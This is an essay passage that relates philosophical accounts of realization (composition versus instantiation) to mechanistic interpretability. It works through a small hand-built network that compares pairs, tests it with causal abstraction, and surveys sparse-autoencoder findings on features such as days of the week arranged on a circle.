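Gillett (2010), in *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, argues that the subset view does not describe how scientists explain properties by what makes them up. An argument on The Brains Blog gives the main reason. It borrows a label from Daniel Dennett, "homuncular explanation", after the little man inside the head who supposedly explains how we see but who would need to see as well. We can set out the argument in steps:

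1. Compositional explanations explain why a thing has a power by citing things with quite different powers, as chemists explain why a diamond scratches glass by citing atoms that scratch nothing.
2. On the subset view, whatever realizes a property already has all of that property's powers.
3. So if compositional explanations relied on the subset relation, they would always explain why one entity has a power by citing another entity that has the same power.
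4. Explanations of that type are homuncular and lack what makes compositional explanations valuable.
5. So compositional explanations do not rely on the subset relation.

The weak point is the third step, which moves from properties to entities. The subset view requires one thing to have both properties. If a diamond's lattice structure realizes its hardness, both are properties of the diamond, and no second entity inside it has the power to scratch glass. A homunculus would have to be a second entity, distinct from the whole. If Bennett is right about what the subset view needs, the lattice structure and the hardness also share a single power to scratch glass.

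But a weaker form of the objection still applies. Saying that the diamond is hard because it has a structure with the powers of hardness doesn't explain how carbon atoms give it that structure, or why the structure resists scratching. To explain those things, we need to know about the bonds between atoms. So Gillett is right that shared powers don't give chemists the explanation they want, but this doesn't show that the relation fails to hold.

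Polger and Shapiro accuse Gillett of begging the question. Gillett objects that flat views don't count the atoms' properties as realizers of hardness, but on a flat view those properties can't be realizers, because no atom has the powers of something hard. They add that philosophers introduced realization to explain how things such as minds and money can exist in a physical world, not how large things depend on small ones.

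Endicott thinks both relations are needed, with the flat theory specifying what something realizes and the part-whole theory explaining how. On the combined account, a property G realizes a property F in a system in virtue of the properties of the system's parts. A diamond has its hardness by having a lattice structure, and it has that structure because of its atoms. Similarly, a computer can process an argument of the form "A or B; not A; so B" by having a certain structure of logic gates, and it has that structure because of its individual circuits.

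Gillett objects that the middle item is unnecessary. Once biologists have described how the subunits of an ion channel move, it seems "almost perversely profligate" to add a further property of being made up of subunits arranged in that way. Endicott concedes that nothing within the biology of the channel requires this property, but defends it by comparing the channel with the voltage-responsive gates that electrical engineers build. A general theory of such gates must connect with some property of the whole channel.

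Endicott has the stronger argument, at least when people want to compare systems. To explain how one channel opens, we only need to describe its parts and their movements. But to say that a channel and an electronic switch are both voltage-sensitive gates, we have to describe each as a whole. Polger and Shapiro would still dispute the use of the word "realization" for both relations, because they think it only hides what is wrong with Gillett's account.

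### Properties as aspects of what realizes them

Gualtiero Piccinini's position lies between Gillett's and the subset view. In Piccinini's *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, composition relates parts to wholes, and realization relates the properties of the parts to the properties of the whole. This is close to Gillett's view, but Piccinini adds that a higher-level property is an *aspect* of its lower-level realizers, one that stays the same through some changes in them. He presents this as an improvement on the subset view.

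A ship's planks and nails, for example, do many things that the ship doesn't do, such as holding one another together, but collectively they do everything the ship does. If a carpenter replaces a plank, the ship can still float and carry cargo, because those abilities don't depend on that particular plank. Piccinini concludes that the whole is neither more nor less fundamental than its parts. Its properties aren't identical to theirs, but they aren't wholly separate either.

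The aspect view keeps the subset view's attractive claim that the higher level adds no power from outside, but it doesn't require any single part to have the ship's powers. It therefore escapes Gillett's objection, since it doesn't need any plank to carry cargo across an ocean. However, the view depends heavily on the word "collectively", because the planks do what the ship does only when shipwrights have put them together properly. To say that floating is an aspect of what the planks do therefore assumes that they already compose a ship. Piccinini accepts something close to this, since on this view understanding a higher level requires a mechanistic explanation of how its realizer constitutes it. The view also faces a new form of Paolini Paoletti's question, which is which aspects count as properties of the ship.

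### Two questions to ask of any case

None of these philosophers sorts cases in exactly the following way, but most of their disagreements turn on two questions. When someone explains a property of a whole by citing a lower-level property, we can ask:

- Is the bearer of the lower-level property the whole itself or only a proper part of it?
- Does that bearer, just by having the lower-level property, have the very property we want to explain?

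The answers give four combinations:

| Bearer of the lower-level property | It thereby has the property in question | It does not thereby have it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole | A door is red by being scarlet | A piece of paper has a certain printed pattern and is money |
| A proper part | A phone adds because its chip adds | A diamond is hard because of atoms that are not hard |

A scarlet door is a clear example of instantiation. Because it is scarlet, it must be red, whatever else is true of the door or its surroundings.

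The banknote is different, because a perfect forgery has the same printed pattern and is not money. Being money also depends on who printed the note and on what the law says. Robert Wilson (2004), in *Realization*, calls realizations that extend beyond the bearer "wide". His example is an organism's fitness, which depends on its environment as well as its body. In Craver's example from computation, a circuit subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2. Since 3 is the logarithm of 1,000 and 1 is the logarithm of 10, the circuit has also divided 1,000 by 10 and got 100. This holds only if its inputs and output stand for logarithms, which nothing inside the circuit determines.

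The phone's chip already has the ability to add that we ascribe to the whole phone. But the chip and the phone are different things, and the phone has this ability only if the chip receives numbers from the keypad and sends results to the screen. If someone cuts the connection to the screen, the chip can still add, but the phone is useless as a calculator. Other properties don't pass from part to whole at all. For example, the phone doesn't weigh a gram just because the chip does.

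The phone is also where Gillett's label really fits, since we explain the phone's ability to add by citing a chip that can add. This explanation tells a repairer which component to replace, but it doesn't explain how the chip itself can add. The chip's ability depends on logic gates, simple components that each turn a few on-or-off signals into another. No single gate can add 27 and 15, but enough gates can if they are wired together properly.

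The gates, like the atoms of the diamond, belong in the last of the four boxes. To compose the property, the parts also have to fill the role together. The phone's case is in the same box because it can't add either, but it contributes nothing to the adding.

Whether a part has the property we want to explain in the whole can depend on how precisely we state that property. If we ask why a 30 kg table has mass, each leg has the property too, but if we ask why the table has a mass of 30 kg, no leg does. People can therefore disagree about whether a part "has the same property" as the whole because they state the property more or less precisely.

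### When both relations hold

A musical chord involves both composition and instantiation. When three people sing C, E and G together, each sings only one note, but the notes compose a C major chord. The chord instantiates the property of being major by being a C major chord.

Different changes affect composition and instantiation. If the person singing E drops to E flat, the chord becomes minor because the intervals between the notes have changed. If all three singers move up by the same interval, every note changes, but the chord is still major, say D major. We have to know how notes combine to predict the first result, and what major chords have in common to predict the second.

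Likewise, the three-neuron layer's activations make up its vector, and the layer has its reading along the cat direction by having that vector. Other vectors can give the same reading, just as C major and D major have different notes but are both major. The reading belongs to the layer, which is only part of the network. If someone says that *the network* has detected a cat, the case is more like the phone and its chip, and we have to ask how the layer is connected to the rest of the network.

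## A small network worked through by hand

Composition and instantiation are easier to tell apart in a network small enough to work through on paper. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe one with thirteen units. They chose its weights by hand, so it is tidier than a trained network would be.

The network does a task that psychologists use to test whether people and animals can recognise relations between relations. The subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two diamonds are like two smiling faces, and a diamond with a circle is like a smile with a frown, but two diamonds are not like a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that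 they can.

An obvious procedure is to compare the first two objects, compare the second two, and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues draw it as a circuit with seven variables. A1 to A4 are the objects, each coded as 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if the first two are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for the second two. C, the answer, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

### The weights and four runs

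The network has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four units each (h1 to h4 and k1 to k4), and one output (y). Every unit after the inputs adds up its weighted inputs and turns a negative total into zero.

| Unit | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1 on x1, −1 on x2 | max(0, x1 − x2) |
| h2 | −1 on x1, +1 on x2 | max(0, x2 − x1) |
| h3 | +1 on x3, −1 on x4 | max(0, x3 − x4) |
| h4 | −1 on x3, +1 on x4 | max(0, x4 − x3) |
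| k1 | +1 on h1 and h2, −1 on h3 and h4 | max(0, (h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)) |
| k2 | −1 on h1 and h2, +1 on h3 and h4 | max(0, (h3 + h4) − (h1 + h2)) |
| k3 | +1 on h1 and h2 | h1 + h2 |
| k4 | +1 on h3 and h4 | h3 + h4 |
| y | +1 on k1 and k2, −0.99 on k3 and k4 | max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 × (k3 + k4)) |

An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and anything above 0 means that they are not. Take the input 1, 0, 1, 1, in which the first pair differs and the second matches. Only h1 is active, at 1 − 0 = 1. That makes k1 and k3 both 1 and leaves k2 and k4 at 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the pairs are not alike, which is correct. Here is that run with three others:

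| Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Alike |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Alike |

The last two weights in the first table are −0.99, although Geiger and colleagues print them as +0.99. With the plus sign, the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1.98 instead of 0, and the network wrongly treats two pairs of unequal values as not alike. They almost certainly intended a minus sign. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) subtracts these two terms in its formula for a larger version of the same network.

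k3 and k4 matter when differences come in several sizes. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would give the same answers without them. But if the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, then k1 is 2, and without the subtraction the network would wrongly output "not alike". With it, the total is 2 − 0.99 × 4 = −1.96, which becomes 0. The weight has to be slightly weaker than −1, because at exactly −1 a matching pair next to a differing one would also give 0.

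### What the first two units register

If the first two objects are 1 and 0, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If they are 0 and 1, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. If they are the same, both units are 0.

Neither unit alone indicates that the objects are the same. When h1 is 0, the objects may be the same, or they may be 0 and 1. When h2 is 0, they may be the same, or they may be 1 and 0. Both units are needed to determine whether the objects are the same. Geiger and colleagues accordingly write that h3 and h4, the corresponding units for the second pair, "together represent sameness" of facial expression.

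Difference is a little easier to detect than sameness, because one active unit is enough to show that the objects differ, while it always takes two inactive units to show that they are the same. Which unit is active when the objects differ depends on the input.

### Matching the network to the circuit

The network and the circuit give the same answers, but a network could do that while working in a completely different way. Causal abstraction is a stricter relation. It requires a translation from the states of the network to the states of the circuit, and another from changes in the network to changes in the circuit. We can then make a change in the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change first, make it in the circuit and run that. If both routes lead to the same result for every change that the translation covers, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the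 network. In symbols, where N is the network, M the circuit, i a change, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of changes:

τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(M with ω(i))

Geiger and colleagues call this general relation an exact transformation. Constructive abstraction is a special case in which each variable of the circuit has its own set of units in the network, no unit belongs to two sets, and a separate rule for each set translates the states of its units into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no set. In this network, A1 to A4 correspond to the four inputs, B1 to h1 and h2, B2 to h3 and h4, and C to the output. The four k units belong to no set. Under the translation rules, B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal, and C is 1 if y is not above 0.

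Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that such a matching breaks down into three operations. The first drops the units that correspond to nothing, here the k units. The second merges units, so h1 and h2 become a single variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third merges values, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different".

The second and third operations look a lot like composition and instantiation. Merging units combines several things into one, as composition does, while merging values replaces specific states of a thing with a more general state of the same thing, as when we count scarlet as red. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make part of this connection when they explain the merging of values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at any shade of red. They do not link the merging of units to composition, and the likeness is only partial, because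 grouping two units under one name does not explain how they do anything together. Still, the likeness means that we cannot tell from a successful constructive abstraction alone which of the two relations we have found, and in this network the abstraction involves both.

### Copying two units, and copying one

The usual way to test a proposed matching is to copy internal states from one run into another. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and the answer is "not alike". On 1, 1, 0, 0, the first pair matches and both h1 and h2 are 0. Copying these two zeros into the first run makes all four h units 0, so the output is 0 and the answer changes to "alike". The corresponding change in the circuit sets B1 to 1. B2 is already 1, so C becomes 1, which also means "alike".

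The circuit gets every other intervention of this type right too. When both units are copied, h1 + h2 and h3 + h4 are each always 0 or 1, so there are only four combinations to check. The table of runs covers three of them. In the fourth, h1 + h2 is 0 and h3 + h4 is 1, so k2 and k4 are both 1 and the output is 0.01, which means "not alike" and matches the circuit's answer. For their larger network, which handles three shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to confirm the match over more than half a million interventions.

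Copying only h1 between the same two runs leaves the answer at "not alike", even though the copied value came from a matching pair, because h1 is 0 in both runs. Copying only h2 does change the answer. If the starting input had been 1, 0, 0, 0, copying h1 would have changed the answer and copying h2 would have had no effect. So no single unit always transfers the result of the first comparison when copied.

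These single-unit copies aren't evidence for or against the constructive abstraction. The circuit has one variable for the two units together and none for h1 alone, so it doesn't predict what happens when only h1 is changed.

### A state that no input produces

Copying a single unit can also put the network into a state that no input could produce. If we start again with 0, 1, 0, 0, where h2 is 1, and copy in h1 from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, where h1 is 1, then both units are 1. For an input to produce this state, x1 would have to be both greater than x2 and less than x2.

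The rule for B1 was that the objects are the same if h1 and h2 are equal. In the new state they are equal, so the rule translates it as "same". But every unit in the next layer gives h1 and h2 the same weight: +1 on both, −1 on both, or 0 on both. The next layer therefore depends only on their sum, which is now 2. The results are as follows:

| Second pair | Output of the network | Prediction if (1, 1) means "same" | Prediction if (1, 1) means "different" |
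|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 0.02, not alike | Alike | Not alike |
| Differs | 0, alike | Not alike | Alike |

The rule "the units are equal" gets both cases wrong, and the rule "the sum of the units is zero" gets both right. The two rules agree on every state that an input can produce. Geiger and colleagues' abstraction still holds because constructive abstraction allows rules that cover only some states, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave their rule undefined for any state that no input produces. But "the sum is zero" better describes what the rest of the network responds to.

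It also predicts that setting both units to 0.5 should have exactly the same effect as setting them to 1 and 0. This is correct, since the sum is 1 either way. Setting them to −1 and 1, which would again take an outside intervention, should have the same effect as setting both to 0, and it does, even though the units differ as much as in any of these examples.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a more troubling case of the same kind. In its example, two inputs are always equal and only one of them affects the output. A causal abstraction can match its one input variable to the input that has no effect, and it will pass every test until someone supplies unequal inputs. A commenter suggested adding to the explanation the condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that the predictions would then be correct but the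 explanation would still misdescribe the mechanism.

That reply seems right, and it applies here in a milder form. "The units are equal" identifies the right two units and is wrong only about which of their properties matters. The error was also easy to correct, because the weights of the next layer fit in a small table. In a large model, researchers would usually have to find such errors by testing states outside the normal range, and they may not know which ones to try.

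### Three choices of part

Geiger and colleagues do not ask whether this network's parts compose or instantiate anything, so the analysis here is this report's own. Suppose we want to explain how the network registers that the first two objects differ. As in the discussion of instantiation, we can ask whether the lower-level property belongs to the whole or to a part, and whether having it is enough for having the property we want to explain. The answers depend on what we treat as the parts.

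If the whole is the pair of neurons, its parts are h1 and h2. The property to explain is being active exactly when the objects differ. Neither neuron has this property, since h1 misses the case 0, 1 and h2 misses the case 1, 0. Together they cover both cases. This is composition, because the neurons jointly fill a role that neither fills alone.

The composition is loose, though. We could swap the two units without affecting anything later in the network, and each works without the other. If we fixed h1 at 0, the network would give a wrong answer only for the four of the sixteen possible inputs in which the first two objects are 1 and 0. The two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern are much more tightly organised, because the second depends on the first. By Wimsatt's tests, h1 and h2 are more like the ions that raise the voltage of a nerve fibre, whose contributions largely add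 up.

We can also describe the same two units by their reading along the direction that gives each a weight of 1. This reading is h1 + h2, which equals the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The rest of the network treats the objects as different whenever the reading is above zero, and nothing else has to be combined with it. A reading of 1 is therefore a case of instantiation, because it is a specific way of being above zero, as scarlet is a specific way of being red.

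Strictly, the pair of units instantiates the property by having that reading, because a direction is only a way of measuring the pair. But researchers often treat directions as parts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow single activations, perpendicular directions and whole components such as attention heads to count as separable parts, and hold that experiments must determine whether any particular division is useful. If we count the direction as a part, it is like the chip in the phone, because it already carries the result of the comparison and contributes to the network's answer only because later units take it as input.

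The last option is to explain the whole network's ability to judge whether two pairs are alike. Here the network itself has the lower-level property, which is having these weights and connections. Any network with the same weights and connections would produce the same outputs and respond to interventions in the same way, so it would have the circuit's causal structure. Many different networks could share that structure, so having it is a more general property, and this again looks like instantiation.

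The weights alone don't justify calling it a *judgement about pairs*. Someone also has to treat the inputs as standing for shapes and faces, and an output of 0 as meaning "alike". Under the opposite output convention, the same network would judge whether the pairs are unlike. In this respect, the network is more like the banknote than the scarlet door. Geiger and colleagues are similarly cautious. They treat causal abstraction as necessary for implementing a computation but leave open whether implementation also requires the right representations.

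The arrangement of the units also gives the network its causal structure, so the units compose the whole network's ability. This is consistent with the previous answers because both relations can hold at once, as they do in a musical chord.

### How later layers limit the choice

Some ways of dividing up the network are still better than others. The direction that gives h1 a weight of 1 and h2 a weight of −1 has a reading of x1 − x2, which is 1 if the first object has the higher code, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the codes are equal. A probe trained on this layer could easily learn which object has the higher code, but no later unit uses that information. Changing the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) flips the sign of the reading and has no effect on anything that follows. By the usual definition, this direction is therefore not a feature of the network, although it is just as easy to find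 as the direction that is a feature.

The same two units can also contribute to a different computation if the next layer changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use units with exactly the weights of h1 and h2 in another small network, which outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It adds both units to the sum of the two numbers and halves the total. For 5 and 3, the units are 2 and 0, and the output is (2 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 5. This network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, whereas the network for comparing pairs uses only whether they differ. We couldn't tell which computation the units were part of by studying only h1, h2 and their inputs.

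The later layers depend on h1 and h2 only through their sum, so the difference between them can't carry the comparison, and "the sum is zero" is a better description than "the units are equal". This doesn't settle whether the comparison is carried by the two neurons or by the direction that sums them, because any change to the sum is also a change to at least one of the neurons. In trained networks, it is harder to avoid describing the comparison in terms of directions. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not match the circuit to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded only after rotating the layer's axes, so that the new variables were directions that each involved many neurons. Rotation is a modest re-description of a network, and allowing arbitrary ones would create further problems. But even with rotation alone, whether a comparison is composed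 by its parts or instantiated by one of them depends on whether we count neurons or directions as the parts.

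## Whether neurons compose features or instantiate them

We can see which directions matter in a small hand-built network from its weights, but researchers have to search for them in a trained network. Some of the features they find are single neurons, others are directions that involve many neurons, and a few seem to need a plane or a space with more dimensions. How neurons relate to a feature depends on which kind it is.

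### A feature that is one neuron

Suppose Cammarata is right that one neuron in an image model detects V shapes. That neuron is the feature, so it neither composes the feature nor instantiates it. But it does instantiate properties, such as being active. If its activation is 0.8, it is active by being active to that degree, just as a door is red by being scarlet, and no other neuron in its layer has to contribute.

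Being active isn't enough to make a neuron a V detector, though. A neuron in another network could have an activation of 0.8 because the image contains a dog. This neuron is a V detector because earlier layers activate it when an image contains a V and later layers use its activity. Similarly, a banknote needs more than the right printed pattern to be money.

Composition happens between layers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) mentions an image model in which line features combine into curve features. A V detector could work the same way, by combining a neuron for left-leaning strokes with a neuron for right-leaning strokes. Neither stroke neuron detects a V, but together with the V neuron they form a system that does.

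### Features that are directions

If a feature is a direction, we can describe the activation vector as a sum of features. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it like this:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each v is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take negative values. The direction for "duck" is [0.6, 0.8] and the direction for "capybara" is [0.8, −0.6]. A scene with a prominent duck and a less prominent capybara might then give this sum:

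| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duck, at strength 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Capybara, at strength 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Activation vector | 2 | 1 |

Measuring the vector along the duck direction gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is the strength we started with. The match is exact because the two directions are perpendicular.

The vector is only an aggregate of the two animals' contributions by Wimsatt's tests. For example, the duck reading stays at 2 when the capybara is removed. Endicott's definition of realization allows aggregates, so this is the simplest type of composition under that definition. A sum of features is not composition if composition requires parts that work together.

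The duck reading is also a sum, with neuron 1 supplying 1.2 and neuron 2 supplying 0.8. Neither neuron's activity shows on its own that there is a duck, because cats and ducks both affect both neurons. The neurons therefore compose the reading and the layer instantiates it, as with the cat direction.

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a plain sum loses all structure, so a duck on a capybara gives the same vector as a capybara on a duck. One remedy is to give each position its own directions. In the simplest version, a layer has four neurons, with the upper animal on the first two and the lower animal on the last two. At equal strengths, a duck on a capybara is [0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6], and a capybara on a duck is [0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8]. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more general method that multiplies each animal's vector by a different matrix, so that both can be spread over the same neurons.

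Swapping the animals now changes the vector, but the vector is still a sum, with "duck on top" and "capybara underneath" as its terms. It is therefore an aggregate, even though the scene it represents is organised. This encoding also gives the network two directions for ducks, one for each position, and a search for features would list them separately. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They leave open whether real networks have them, but think that attention heads could easily produce them.

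### Days of the week on a circle

Some features may need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if it can be split into two smaller features that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude could be, or never active at the same time, like features for different breeds of dog. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways.

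Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The researchers grouped similar directions and looked at the shapes each group produced. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group.

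If we number the days from Monday as 0, day α is at the point [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate on the first axis, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The second axis gives each day a different coordinate but puts the days in the wrong order, with Monday between Friday and Thursday. It also fails for times between days, because a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday has the same second coordinate as Tuesday, 0.78. Points between days occur in practice, since Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very late" on a given day closer to the following day.

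Arithmetic on days also requires both axes. Moving two days ahead is always the same turn of about 103 degrees on the circle, but on the second axis alone it raises the value by 0.97 when starting from Monday and lowers it by 0.35 when starting from Tuesday.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task.

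They then took the activation vectors at the word for the starting day, kept the five directions along which these varied most, and trained a probe to map each vector to its day's point on the circle. With the probe, they could change the day from Monday to Thursday, for example, by moving the point to Thursday's position and replacing the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. A model that uses the circle should then answer as if the prompt had mentioned Thursday. They tried six replacement days for each of the 49 prompts, making 294 interventions.

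For each intervention, they subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original answer, so a negative result means the model preferred the new one. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. In the early layers of both models, moving the point worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector. A plane taken from the sparse autoencoder, rather than from a probe fitted to the prompts, gave −2.01 in layer 8. That plane also worked in layer 6, where the layer 8 probe had almost no effect, so the circle is unlikely to be an artefact of fitting the probe.

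Because the researchers averaged out the rest of the vector, the experiment shows that the circle is enough to change the answer. It does not rule out that the models also represent the day elsewhere.

Composition and instantiation both apply here, and more clearly than for a single direction. The two coordinates jointly fill a role that neither fills alone, and they are not simply summed, since swapping Monday's coordinates from [1, 0] to [0, 1] gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Instantiation also applies because being at Wednesday's point is a specific way of being on the circle of days. Like colours, the days exclude each other, and some are closer together than others.

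But the axes are unusual parts, because any two perpendicular lines in the plane would serve equally well as axes, whereas a diamond's carbon atoms don't depend on how we describe it. The plane is a better candidate for a part of the network than either axis.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 groups of directions in Mistral and found that only those representing days and months were clearly irreducible. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) instead looked for particular concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and found curved shapes for temperature, age, colour and days. When they moved activations gradually along these shapes, the model's answers also changed gradually.

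### Elephants and big things

Interpretability researchers have debated an imaginary language model that has features for 1,000 animals and for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. They all lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace of activation space, where each animal's direction is a particular mixture of the attributes' directions. Some circuits use the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants. Others might use an attribute, such as furriness to predict trouble for people with allergies, or size to process houses and economies as well as animals. Since the network uses both the animals and the attributes, both are features by the usual definition.

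A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size be [1, 0], furriness [0, 1] and elephant [0.96, 0.28]. When a text mentions an elephant, the activation vector is [0.96, 0.28], which we can write as 1 × elephant or as 0.96 × size + 0.28 × furriness. Adding these two expressions gives [1.92, 0.56], twice the actual vector. Halving all the strengths corrects the total, but it gives elephant a strength of 0.5 and size a strength of 0.48, while the circuits respond to readings of 1 and 0.96. So no sum over all three features can equal the activation vector and also use the strengths the circuits respond to.

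Adding the elephant vector to its size and furriness components counts the same thing twice, as does adding the mass-energy of an ion channel to that of its subunits. Gillett treats this kind of overlap as a mark of composition. It is one here too, since the vector contains nothing beyond its size and furriness components, which are therefore its parts.

The size vector is a part of the elephant vector, but bigness is not a part of an elephant in the way that a trunk is. An elephant is an instance of a kind, big things. This example supports Towl's advice to philosophers not to call red a part of scarlet. Because one vector is a part of the other, it is easy to assume that what they represent is related in the same way.

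The layer also instantiates a size reading of 0.96 by having the elephant vector, so any circuit that responds to size will respond when the text mentions an elephant. A vector for a house could give the same reading. The example fits the subset view, because the effects of a high size reading are among the effects of having the elephant vector.

One objection is that this model has no elephant feature, only attributes that often occur together. To distinguish a tiny, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, the model would need a separate component for being an elephant. The reply is that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that these circuits would be hard to recognise in a description that mentions only attributes. Individual neurons are basic in the same sense as the attributes, and descriptions in terms of neurons are notoriously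 hard to follow.

The reply succeeds if a feature is whatever the network uses. But the objection still shows that this model's concept of an elephant would have less content than ours.

A real model has features with a similar structure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) started with a dictionary of 49,152 directions for GPT-2 and trained another autoencoder to rewrite them as sums of directions from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke up into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, things that are German, and words that start with a capital E. Einstein is an instance of a scientist, but only the *word* "Einstein" starts with a capital E, and electricity is merely associated with physicists. The parts of a vector can therefore have several relations to what the whole vector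 represents. The second autoencoder also captured only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein direction may have a component that belongs to Einstein alone.

### Whether the same features turn up again

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If features are parts of a network, we might expect researchers to find the same ones each time.

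Leask and colleagues found that autoencoders with smaller dictionaries miss some features, while those with larger dictionaries often merge features that smaller ones keep apart. In their example, which uses three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could have six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine directions, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few directions at once, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

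More training data helps an autoencoder's features stabilize, but the autoencoder can reconstruct activations well long before they do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one setup on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet even at 5 million tokens, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations with only a modest loss of accuracy. An autoencoder that reconstructs a network's activations well may therefore still divide them up arbitrarily.

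The results of the most detailed study of this problem are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to rare fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters.

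The unstable features spanned similar spaces from run to run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern using artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is what we would expect if some features are like the circle of days. When Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten directions on an artificial circle, the directions spread out around it, with no natural position for any of them. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can cover the same curved shape with different but equally good sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. Where it does, the individual directions depend on the autoencoder's seed, but the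 space they cover is a property of the network.

High interpretability scores can't establish which features are real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written explanations of the resulting features could still score well, but very few of the features were stable.

### Whether features are the basic units

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for features as basic units. The paper assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary, and proves that this dictionary is essentially the only efficient one if the features occur in enough combinations. Any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. The paper calls the directions in the efficient dictionary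 atoms, and shows that larger autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. They explain merged features as "molecules" made of several atoms. For example, a small dictionary had one direction for the prefix "a". A medium one had directions for "ab", "ap" and "as", each mixed with some of the general "a", but no direction for "a" in general. The largest had separate directions for "a" and for each of the longer prefixes. If this holds generally, combinations like "blue square" appear because the dictionary is too small or allows too few directions at once.

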